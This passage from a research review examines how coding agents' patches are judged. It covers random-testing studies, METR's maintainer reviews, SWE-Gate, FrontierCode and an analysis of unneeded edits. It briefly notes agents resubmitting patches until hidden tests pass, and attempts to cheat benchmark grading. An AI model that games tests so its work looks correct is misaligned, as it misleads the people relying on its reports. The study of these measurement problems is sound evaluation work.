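|---|---|---|
| All patches labeled correct | 6 of 257 | 2.3% |
| Correct patches whose code differs from the human fix | 6 of 87 | 6.9% |
| Alarms on patches labeled correct | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |

Ye and colleagues report the 2.3% rate, but 160 of the 257 patches had the same code as the human fix and so could not behave differently. Removing those and the ten mislabeled patches leaves 87, assuming that the other labels are right. The last row is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to believe an alarm on a patch that a careful reader has approved. None of these rates applies to coding agents, because their patches and tests are quite different.

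### Thirty-five developers and 189 patches

Human readers disagree too, as in the experiment with 35 developers mentioned earlier. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) showed each of the 189 patches from eight repair tools to five of the developers, along with the human fix, the source code and the failing tests.

All five developers agreed on 118 patches, calling 95 wrong and 23 correct. On many of the others, at least one developer answered "I don't know". Excluding those answers, the remaining developers agreed on 155 patches. A majority agreed on 187, calling 152 wrong and 35 correct.

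Developers disagreed more often when the majority judged a patch correct. At least one dissented in 12 of those 35 cases (34%), compared with 20 of the 152 cases (13%) where the majority judged the patch wrong. The difficulty of proving a patch correct probably also explains many of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues left undecided.

Haste probably caused some of the disagreement. Each developer agreed to spend up to an hour on 27 patches, or little more than two minutes per patch. Le and colleagues later asked 11 dissenters to look at a patch again, without telling them that the majority had disagreed. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's verdict.

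The researchers who had built the repair tools gave 166 of the 187 patches (88.8%) the same label as the majority of developers. They called ten patches correct that the developers called wrong, and two wrong that the developers called correct. The researchers were thus somewhat more generous, although they also labeled patches from competitors' tools.

Le and colleagues asked developers, "Is the generated patch semantically equivalent to the correct patch?" A developer who follows this wording has to reject a valid alternative if it behaves differently from the human fix. The 152 patches judged wrong may therefore include some that did what their users needed.

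A patch for a charting library may be a correct patch that was rejected. When the program copied a series of data, the copy kept the old minimum and maximum. The library's developers fixed this by clearing both values in the copy, while three repair tools produced a patch that recalculated them when the program added an item. Of the three groups that built the tools, one called the patch correct, one called it wrong and one was unsure. The developers in the experiment called it wrong, and a test generator found a case where its output differed from that of the human fix. Ye and colleagues later discussed the patch with the two groups that had not accepted it, and they agreed that it was correct. The developers in the experiment may still have answered properly if they were asked whether the patch was equivalent to the human fix, since a correct patch need not be.

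### A five-part record for each verdict

Such disagreements are hard to resolve when a study reports only "correct" or "wrong". Wu and colleagues propose recording five things about the evidence behind each verdict. Here is the record filled in for the random-testing study:

| Part of the record | What to write down | Entry for Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, from what, and whether the tests or their results influenced the patch | EvoSuite and Randoop wrote them from the human fix, after the repair tools had finished |
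| Behavioral scope | Which behavior and inputs the tests cover | Agreement with the human fix on generated inputs, for 117 bugs in five projects; low coverage in one project; no check that inputs are legitimate |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from, and what the patch and its judge have in common | Values and exceptions recorded from the human fix |
| Execution integrity | Versions, errors, skipped tests and repeated runs | Three runs on the human fix to remove flaky tests; Randoop failed to produce tests in 1,080 of 3,510 runs |
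| Label adjudication | Who decides, by what rule, and what remains undecided | At least two authors discussed each alarm; the original researchers confirmed the ten label errors; no undecided category |

The exposure entry is straightforward here but can be tricky for coding agents. Wu and colleagues count a test as visible if its result helped select the patch, even if the agent never saw the test's code. If an agent keeps submitting patches until a hidden test passes, that test counts as visible, and passing it is no longer independent evidence that the patch is correct.

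The oracle entry shows a weakness in the random-testing study. The tests and the people who assigned the original labels both relied on comparison with the human fix, so a fault in that fix could mislead both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

Three runs are also a weak filter for flaky tests, since a test that fails 3% of the time passes all three runs 91% of the time. But the study's 160 patches identical to the human fix are a good control, because any failure on them would have been random, and no test failed on any of them.

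Ye and colleagues confirmed an alarm only if the difference in behavior was related to the original bug and the input was legitimate. Under this rule, an alarm about a patch that broke something unrelated could count as false, although none of their six false alarms seems to be such a case. Anyone who reuses this procedure to measure collateral regressions from coding agents should drop the requirement that the difference be related to the bug.

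Wu and colleagues applied the record to 33 studies and benchmarks but did not measure whether two people would fill it out the same way. They advise against combining the five parts into a score, because strength in one part does not automatically make up for weakness in another. For example, running a test a thousand times does not help if it expects the wrong answer.

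## Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

A project's maintainers know what its users rely on and decide what goes into the code, so they are well placed to judge the kind of patch that Wang and colleagues left undecided. But maintainers can reject a patch for untidy code as well as for breaking something, so the share of patches they reject is not an error rate.

### A small trial in 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with reviews on a small scale. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

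Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core functionality wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to complete each task.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that slices a string by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one. The agent's version appears to return the right slices. Unlike the developers' version, it also checks the type of each argument, and it tests whether a count is zero just after adding one to it. A reviewer might ask for both checks to be removed, but neither does any harm. The function is new, so no existing code depended on it. METR's list of failure types had no entry for breaking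 existing behavior, so this trial provides almost no evidence about regressions.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush published a larger study for METR, this time with real maintainers. Two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

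The benchmark had counted 265 of the patches as resolved. The other 31 had failed its tests, and METR included them to see whether the tests reject good work. The tests had done so on one of the 27 issues these patches covered. In its main results, METR therefore assumes that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This assumption is probably nearly correct for these three projects, although METR did not choose the 31 patches at random.

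METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository, restored to its state before the developers' fix. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would any other pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been told to write proper ones. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection and rated each patch's progress toward being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

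A maintainer could review several patches for the same issue, which might have made the later reviews harsher. METR spread these patches over separate rounds and found no sign of this effect. The probability of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per round, which is well within random variation.

### How 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' own fixes, which METR had picked at random from the 95. Years earlier, the projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 32 (68%). However, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and gave about 85% of them a rating of at least 80%.

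METR took the 68% as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided the agents' results by it:

normalized merge rate = (share of tasks with a patch that the maintainers accept) / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its normalized rate is 34 / 68, or 50%.

The benchmark's scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the merge rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. Together, the two gaps determine the averages behind them:

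| Average over the five models | Agents' patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the benchmark's tests | 57.6% of tasks | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% of tasks | 68% |
| Accepted, after normalization | 33.4% of tasks | 100% |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches (22.7 divided by 57.6), or roughly 105 of the 265, and rejected about 61%. Normalization raises the acceptance rate to 58% and lowers the rejection rate to 42%. METR summarizes the rejection rate as "roughly half".

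The division is exact only if the maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept good patches 68% of the time and bad ones with probability f. Then

share of good patches = (0.394 − f) / (0.68 − f)

This is 58% when f is zero and 51% when f is 10%, so the adjustment may make the agents look slightly better than they are.

The baseline is a bigger source of uncertainty. It comes from only 47 human patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Even if the agents' results were exact, the normalized gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the gap, which leaves out this uncertainty.

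METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, a rating of at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 59% of the passing agent patches met it, compared with about 85% of the human ones, so fussiness about final details does not explain the whole gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could choose among three reasons for rejecting a patch:

- *Core functionality*: the patch does not resolve the issue correctly, or it has bugs.
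- *Breaks other code*: the patch touches unrelated code and causes breakages.
- *Code quality*: the code is verbose, ignores the project's conventions or has similar faults.

Only the second describes collateral regressions, and it does not cover all of them. In the agent's patch for the calendar program, the lost minus sign is a collateral regression, but the fault is inside `minutes`, the function the issue was about, so a maintainer who noticed it could reasonably choose "core functionality". The misread "2h" is also a core functionality failure, and the rewritten `label` is a matter of code quality. Since each review has only one main reason, the patch would probably count as a core functionality failure, and the regression would not appear in the results.

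A bar chart in METR's article shows how often maintainers gave each reason for rejecting a patch, but the text gives no percentages. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, a deputy chief technology officer at the Java company Azul, concluded from the chart that maintainers rarely rejected patches for breaking other code. He takes this as a sign that patches that pass the tests work for the project as a whole. That goes too far, because maintainers could have recorded a regression under "core functionality" or missed it.

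Functional errors were more prominent, and METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. These patches had passed the fail-to-pass tests, so maintainers were reporting either a partial fix or another bug that the tests missed.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found core functionality errors in more of its patches. With Claude Opus 4, many of the failures shifted from broken tests to poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

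The 24-point gap combines regressions with partial fixes, ordinary bugs and complaints about style, so it is not a regression rate. A model that wrote correct but clumsy code could have the same gap as one that broke something every time. The gap is also a difference between two shares of all tasks, including those with no passing patch.

### No tests to run and no second attempt

The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the service that runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change, because it could not be kept active for such old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but some resolved patches fail the project's full test suite. Continuous integration would normally show the maintainer which test failed. In this study, maintainers had to notice the fault by reading the patch, so they probably missed some regressions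 that a normal review would have caught.

The agents had one attempt and got no reviewer feedback. The human patches in the baseline were the versions that the projects finally merged, in many cases presumably after a reviewer had asked for changes. The study therefore compares first drafts with finished work, and a maintainer who rejects an agent's first draft may accept a revised version. METR points out that agents could probably fix many of the quality problems with better instructions or feedback.

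The normalization should remove part of the effect of the issues' age, because the human patches are affected too. A project's conventions can change over several years, and a maintainer today may dislike code that was normal when the issue was opened. Age may also help a patch, because a maintainer who recognizes a fix already in the project could be inclined to accept it.

The normalized gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only four maintainers reviewed the patches, with one each for Sphinx and pytest, so it is impossible to tell whether agents really do worse on pytest or its reviewer was stricter with them.

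The evidence on progress over time is weaker still. METR found that normalized merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR excluded GPT-5 to keep only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, normalized merge rates rose faster than benchmark scores.

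A post on the forum LessWrong, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further and argued from the same merge rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It predicted each model's merge rate from those of the others. Assuming a constant rate gave the best predictions, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for a rising line. But five models are too few to distinguish a flat trend from a modest rise, and commenters noted that they included both flagships and cheaper models. All five are more than a year old, so the study doesn't show how often maintainers would accept patches from the models of late 2026.

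### Rejections in real projects

In real projects, maintainers have automated checks and can ask for changes, but they often don't explain their decisions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 480 rejected pull requests in which coding agents had tried to fix performance problems. In 61%, nobody gave a reason. A regression or an incorrect result was the stated reason in 8%, or about 38 cases. Other reasons included inactivity (9%), objections to the design (6%) and doubts about whether the change made the program faster (6%).

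About one in five rejections with a stated reason involved a regression or an incorrect result. That share combines old behavior that broke with new behavior that never worked, and the rejections without a stated reason could include any number of either, so the figure is not a rate of collateral regressions.

Running the rejected code can reveal more than reading the discussion. *Merged, Not Measured* reran a sample of these fixes, including one for browser-use, a library that AI models use to operate web pages. With the patch, the program ran 1.19 times as fast but found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page and mislabeled some of the page's styles. Assuming that the old code found all 2,000, this is a clear collateral regression. An AI model that relies on the library would be missing a third of the buttons and links. Some of the speedup may even come from skipping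 those elements.

### SWE-Gate: review comments as tests

Some of reviewers' requests are precise enough to test automatically. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 303 tasks built from such requests, drawn from 75 Python projects. Each task has functional tests, which check whether a patch fixes the reported bug, and constraint tests, which check whether it also meets a requirement taken from a code review.

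One such requirement comes from Pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the right form. A contributor wanted to let users leave out certain extra fields when they save an object. The first version changed the format of Pydantic's core schema, which other programs read. A reviewer objected that this would break those programs and suggested adding an optional parameter instead. The first version would pass a functional test that checks whether the extra fields disappear from the output, but it would fail a test that checks whether code written for the old format still works.

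He and colleagues did not simply attach the comment to the original pull request, because models may have memorized the solution. They moved each requirement to a different project, in these steps:

1. A language model reads review comments on merged pull requests and extracts the changes that reviewers explicitly asked for.
2. Filters discard requests about formatting, naming, documentation and tests. A model keeps a request only if a patch could plausibly fix the issue without meeting it.
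3. An agent finds a suitable place in another project, inserts a bug there and writes a functional test that fails because of the bug.
4. The agent writes a constraint test and two repairs. One fixes the bug but violates the constraint, and the other satisfies both.
5. The software runs the tests on all of these versions. A language model then looks for unnatural tasks, and people inspect the ones that remain.

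The two repairs are a useful safeguard because the first proves that the constraint checks something the functional test doesn't, and the second proves that a patch can satisfy both. Neither shows that the second project's maintainers would care about the constraint, since the review comment behind it came from another project.

### Agents that knew the constraint

He and colleagues ran four models under two conditions. In one, the agent received the constraint in plain language along with the issue. In the other, it received only the issue. The hidden tests were the same both times. The counts for the second condition follow from the published percentages:

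| Model | Told: fixed the bug | Told: also met the constraint | Not told: fixed the bug | Not told: also met the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 229 | 125 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 217 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 212 | 115 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 48 | 10 |
| Total | 644 | 423 | 706 | 360 |

The study's main result is that, even when given the constraint, agents violated it in 221 (34.3%) of the 644 patches that fixed the bug. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, fixed 227 bugs but met the constraint in only 160 of those cases. Because the agents were given the constraint, these failures differ from those where a hidden test requires a function name that the issue never mentions.

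Agents that were not given the constraint violated it in 346 of 706 cases, or 49%. This condition is closer to a first submission in a real project, where the contributor learns of such a requirement only when a reviewer raises it.

When the agents were told about the extra requirement, the number of patches that met both requirements rose by 63, but the number that fixed the bug fell by 62. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement may make the task more complex or lead the agent away from a simple repair that would have worked. They ran each model only once per task and condition, so some of the drop may be chance, although all four models fixed fewer bugs.

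The 34.3% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary tasks, because the construction process discards any place in the code where every sensible repair would satisfy the constraint. Each remaining task therefore has at least one sensible repair that violates the constraint. A typical bug fix may have no such repairs or several.

### How many constraints protect existing behavior

He and colleagues sorted the constraints into ten categories, and a constraint can belong to more than one. The largest category, with 152 tasks, concerns errors, such as which exception a function raises and what its message contains. Only 55 of the 303 tasks (18%) concern compatibility or the retirement of old features, the category closest to collateral regressions. In 86 tasks, the patch must preserve the order of items or the arguments that one function passes to another.

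The published rates also make it possible to count the violations in each category. The table adds up the four models, all of which knew the constraint:

| Constraint | Tasks | Patches that fixed the bug | Of these, violated the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility and deprecation | 55 | 114 | 32 (28%) |
| Order and arguments preserved | 86 | 156 | 36 (23%) |
| Fix must apply beyond the reported case | 62 | 146 | 70 (48%) |
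| All tasks | 303 | 644 | 221 (34%) |

The first two categories account for at most 68 of the 221 violations, since some tasks may fall in both. The agents did much worse when the repair had to cover more than the reported case, and those violations resemble partial fixes. In the PatchDiff sample, by contrast, collateral regressions outnumbered partial fixes by 14 to 6. The two results are compatible because the mix of constraints in SWE-Gate depends on which review comments He and colleagues could turn into tests. The table shows which requirements agents find hard to meet, not how often each type of error occurs in practice.

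Some violations in the other categories may also be regressions, and some in the first two may not be. In one task, a function exports a table to the file format of the statistics program Stata, and the inserted bug makes it silently accept data types it cannot store. The functional test requires an error, and the constraint test requires the error message to name the unsupported type. A patch with a vaguer message violates the constraint but breaks nothing, because the code the agent received gave no error at all.

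The validation in He et al. does not require running the constraint test on the buggy program before the agent changes it. Doing so would separate regressions from requirements that the agent left unmet, as it would for SWE-ABS's tests.

### FrontierCode: separate criteria for regressions and scope

A third approach is to have maintainers write down in advance what would make them reject a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that Cognition built with more than 20 open-source maintainers. Each maintainer spent over 40 hours per task. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare such products and in persuading them that older benchmarks are inadequate.

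FrontierCode grades each patch on six criteria, and unlike METR's reviewers, it scores regressions and needless changes separately:

| Criterion | Question | Typical check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | hidden tests |
| Regression safety | Does it break anything that exists? | a command, such as one that runs existing tests, must finish without an error |
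| Mechanical cleanliness | Does it pass the project's build and style checks? | a command, as above |
| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the problem? | they must fail on the unpatched code |
| Scope | Does it change only what it needs to? | limits on which files, how many lines and which parts of a file may change |
| Code quality | Is it readable and in keeping with the project? | a language model applies written instructions |

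The calendar patch would pass a regression check that runs the existing tests. A scope rule that allows changes only inside `minutes` would catch the rewritten `label` but not the lost minus sign, because that fault is inside `minutes`.

The hidden tests are also less likely to reject correct patches, because a language model can adapt them to the agent's code when, for instance, the agent has chosen a different function name. This addresses the problem that OpenAI found in pylint-4551, but the model might also remove a check that the patch should have failed.

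For each task, the maintainer decides which requirements are *blockers*, faults serious enough to prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at each level of reasoning effort and reported the best level. These were the results in June 2026:

| Model | All 150 tasks | Hardest 100 | Hardest 50 |
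|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 34.3% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37% | 16% | 3.8% |

The 13.4% emphasized in the announcement covers only the hardest third of the tasks. If Opus 4.8's best scores in all three columns came from the same effort level, it averaged about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks.

None of these scores shows how often a model broke something, because they merge all six criteria. In the task that Lu and colleagues describe in detail, the agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines:

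```cpp
// what the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. The maintainer treated the first version as a blocker because someone might later change where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, and the second line would then go somewhere else. The concern is sensible, but the agent's patch causes no difference in behavior and still scores zero, the same as a patch that deleted a feature would.

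Outsiders also can't check how well the criteria work, because Cognition has kept the tasks private so that models do not train on them. Cognition used Devin to look for ways to cheat the grading. In one place it says that FrontierCode's rate of false positives (wrong patches that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Elsewhere it gives the same 81% for all grading errors, including correct patches that fail, and compares FrontierCode with other leading benchmarks in general.

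Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version of the benchmark that scores a run zero if the agent looked up the solution online. It lists Devin, Cognition's own product, among the agent programs that run the models. Cognition could make the results much more informative, without releasing any tasks, by publishing how many patches failed each criterion and how many failed only on regression safety.

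## Reverting each edit to see whether the task needed it

Many researchers take a patch's size as a sign that it contains changes nobody asked for, because agents' patches tend to be much larger than developers'. Limits on changed lines, like the one in FrontierCode's scope rules, rely on the same inference. If it is correct, size is an easy way to flag patches that risk collateral regressions, since every unrequested change could break something. In November 2026, Goel and colleagues tested the inference on 7,660 resolved patches from 18 models by removing the pieces of each patch one at a time and rerunning the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the extra edits were tests that the agents had written.

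### What patch size can show

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the resolved patches of 28 repair systems with the developers' fixes on SWE-bench Verified. All 28 changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 121.78% more.

Part of this excess is unrelated to the fix. The four systems with the largest patches also left test files or bug-reproduction scripts in them most often. One system's patches were on average 15,143% larger than the developers' fixes, and 320 of its 341 resolved patches contained such files. But the median system left them in only seven patches, so these files can't explain the median excess.

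The averaging explains some of the rest. Luo and colleagues calculated a ratio for each task and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to tiny fixes. Suppose an agent changes ten lines in each of two tasks, and the developers changed two lines in the first and ten in the second. The ratios are 5 and 1, so the average is 3, or 200% more than the developers. But the agent changed 20 lines in total and the developers changed 12, a difference of only 67%.

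The size of the reference fix also depends on the benchmark. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, examined 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had resolved on five benchmarks. The model's patches were larger than the reference on FeatBench, smaller on FeatureBench and about the same size on the other three. A third of the reference lines on FeatureBench are comments and documentation, which an agent can omit and still pass the tests.

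Inferring excess from a patch's size works better when the smallest possible fix is known. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so each function could be fixed by changing at most two lines. For one bug with a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Of the 530 passing repairs that went furthest beyond the minimal fix, 34.7% changed the function's output, its side effects or the way it modifies its inputs. Some of these changes are probably collateral regressions. A real repository has no known minimal fix, so Goel and colleagues needed another way to identify excess.

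### How the method works

They call it Delta Residue Attribution. It has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits and note which step last wrote each line. If the replay does not reproduce the submitted patch exactly, leave the patch out.
2. Split the patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines. A new file counts as one block. Each block is code, a test, documentation, configuration, or a comment or formatting change.
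3. Label the step that wrote each block as debugging, fixing or cleaning up. A language model does this where two simple rules do not settle it.
4. Revert one block, keep the rest of the patch, and run the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The block is needed if any test now fails.

For a patch with blocks u₁, …, uₖ, let n(u) be 1 if block u is needed and 0 if it isn't. Then

necessity = (n(u₁) + … + n(uₖ)) / k

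A patch scores 1 if removing any single block makes a test fail. The main results count only code blocks.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function called `parse_date`, which raises an error on an empty string when it should return `None`. The task's only test checks the empty string. The agent's patch has four blocks:

| Block | Purpose when written | Test result without it | Verdict |
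|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the input's type | trying out an idea | passes | unneeded |
| Debugging message | trying out an idea | passes | unneeded |
| Return `None` for an empty string | fixing the bug | fails | needed |
| New name for a local variable | revising the fix | passes | unneeded |

Only one of the four blocks was needed, so the necessity is 1/4. The three unneeded blocks differ in risk. Renaming a local variable doesn't affect users, but adding the type check might. If `parse_date` used to accept a date object and the check now rejects it, the patch has introduced a collateral regression that the test can't detect.

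The method can also miss a regression. In the calendar program, the agent's rewrite of `minutes` is one block, and reverting it makes "1h30" crash again. The method therefore counts the block as needed, even though the block also causes the lost minus sign. The only block the method flags is the harmless change to `label`.

Reverting blocks one at a time wrongly classifies some blocks as needed and others as unneeded. If an agent adds a helper function and a call to it, removing either one crashes the program, so both count as needed even if the program would work without the pair. If two blocks each fix the bug independently, both count as unneeded.

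### Most of the extra edits are tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but the models' patches include tests and the reference fixes don't. Outside test files, the ratio is 1.09. For code blocks alone, it is 0.86.

Goel and colleagues define extra edits as all test edits plus any other blocks that can be reverted without making the tests fail. Of these, 61% are to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation and 5% to comments or formatting. Test edits count as extra only because the benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so reverting an agent's tests cannot change the result.

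Many of these tests are useful. The researchers inserted 1,962 small bugs into the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

Tests make up a smaller share of the extra edits on larger tasks. The study also includes 932 patches from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages. In those patches, code makes up 58% of the extra edits and tests 26%.

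### Eleven percent of a patch, or 26% of all blocks

Agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified have an average necessity score of 0.887, so on average 11% of the code blocks in a patch are unneeded. Developers' patches score 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash scored lower.

The 11% is an average over patches, and more than half of the patches have only one code block. That block always counts as needed, because reverting it brings back the bug. Across all patches, 3,987 of about 15,200 blocks (26%) were not needed to pass the tests. For developers' patches, the figure is 434 of 1,317 (33%).

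The tests probably don't check everything the developers wanted, since it seems unlikely that developers wasted a third of their edits. On SWE-Bench Pro, less than half of the code in the developers' own patches is needed to pass the tests. A low necessity score can therefore mean either that the patch has unnecessary edits or that the tests check too little.

### Why the comparison with developers reverses

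To see what the unneeded blocks do, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran each script on the full agent patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developers' version. They could do this for 3,559 of the 3,987 blocks:

| Result | Blocks |
|---|---|
| The developers' version behaves like the full agent patch | 1,263 (35.5%) |
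| The developers' version behaves like the patch without the block | 1,586 (44.6%) |
| The developers' version matches sometimes one, sometimes the other | 133 (3.7%) |
| The developers' version matches neither | 169 (4.7%) |
| The scripts found no change in behavior | 408 (11.5%) |

Of the blocks, 3,151 (89%) changed the program's behavior. The share depends on which model writes the scripts. On 388 blocks that both models examined, GPT-6.1 Sol found a change in 89% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 81%.

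The first row contains blocks that the tests had wrongly marked as unneeded, since the developers wanted the same behavior. Goel and colleagues therefore use a stronger oracle that counts these blocks as needed. Under this oracle the agents fall behind the developers. A third rule, which counts any block that changes behavior as needed, puts them slightly ahead again:

| A block counts as needed if removing it | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead |
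|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| makes a test fail, or removes behavior that the developers' version has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behavior | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The stronger oracle favors the developers by construction because it compares every block with their version. A developer's block always agrees with that version, so any developer block that changes behavior counts as needed, even if the task didn't require it. An agent's block has to match a choice the developers made. This is why the developers' score is the same in the last two rows while the agents' score differs by more than five points.

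The −4.5 points are therefore poor evidence that agents over-edit more than developers, though they do show that agents add behavior the developers' fix lacks. A fairer comparison would grade a second developer's independent fix for the same issue against the first developer's.

### Unneeded blocks as candidates for regressions

The 1,586 blocks in the second row of the script results are the best place to look for collateral regressions. They change behavior, no test requires them, and the developers' version does not include the change. They make up about a tenth of all the agents' code blocks, or roughly one for every four patches.

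But they are only candidates, because the scripts, like differentiating tests, cannot distinguish a harmless addition, such as accepting a capital H, from an error, such as a lost minus sign. In the PatchDiff sample, Wang and colleagues found clear errors in fewer than half of the patches that diverged because of extra changes.

Nobody has adjudicated the 1,586 blocks this way. Goel and colleagues prepared a set of 80 blocks for people to label but left the labeling to future work. They did find that 43% of the flagged blocks lie outside every function the developers changed. That makes those blocks suspicious, but an agent may have good reasons to fix a bug in a different place than the developers did.

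### Where unneeded code comes from

Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered the hypothesis that much of the excess would be left over from debugging, like two of the blocks in the `parse_date` example. This was wrong for code, where only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks (4%) came from debugging steps. Another 83% came from steps where the agent was writing its fix, and 11% came from revisions. Telling agents to clean up after debugging would therefore remove very little of the unneeded code.

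Models with similar resolve rates leave different amounts of unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per resolved task. Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved 81.4% and left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between resolve rate and necessity is −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

On DeepSWE, the correlation between resolve rate and necessity is −0.59, so models that resolve more tasks also tend to write more code that isn't needed to pass the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 49.6% of the tasks with a necessity of 0.866, while Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved 68.1% with a necessity of 0.730. Adjusting for which tasks each model resolved weakens the correlation only slightly, to −0.52.

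One possible reason is that stronger models build more complete features, including parts that the tests never use. Goel and colleagues did not run their scripts on DeepSWE, so the "unneeded" code there could include a lot that users would want. The correlation is also based on only 17 models, many of them closely related.

### Removing unneeded code automatically

Unneeded code is worth removing even when it is harmless, because reviewers can count verbosity against a patch, as the maintainers could in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Goel and colleagues tried two ways to remove unneeded code without using the benchmark's hidden fail-to-pass tests. In the first, a model has to justify each part of its patch and drop what it can't justify. In the second, software reverts every block it can remove without making the visible tests fail.

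In the table, precision is the share of removed blocks that were really unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed, both according to the stronger oracle:

| Method | Patches | Code blocks removed | Precision | Recall | Patches that still resolve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits its own patch | 6,345 | 1,238 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Revert blocks, checking with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 997 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
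| Revert blocks, checking with the agent's tests and the pass-to-pass tests | 2,495 | 863 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

With both groups of tests, reverting blocks removes about two thirds of the unneeded code. But more than half of the blocks it removes, about 460 of 863, were needed. Most of these contained behavior that neither the agent nor the project had tested.

The 89.1% also makes this method look safer than it is. The method never removes a patch's last code block, and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches have only one, so it could not have damaged them. The roughly 270 failures must all come from the other 1,027 patches, more than a quarter of which no longer resolved their task. I would use the method to show a reviewer which blocks lack tests, not to delete those blocks automatically.

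Luo and colleagues instead trained a small model to rewrite finished patches more concisely. In its default mode, the model cut the patches' average size from 242% above the developers' fixes to 4% above, mostly without losing resolved tasks. But the rewritten patches added 40% fewer net lines than the developers' fixes, so the model may have removed behavior that the developers wanted and the tests did not check.

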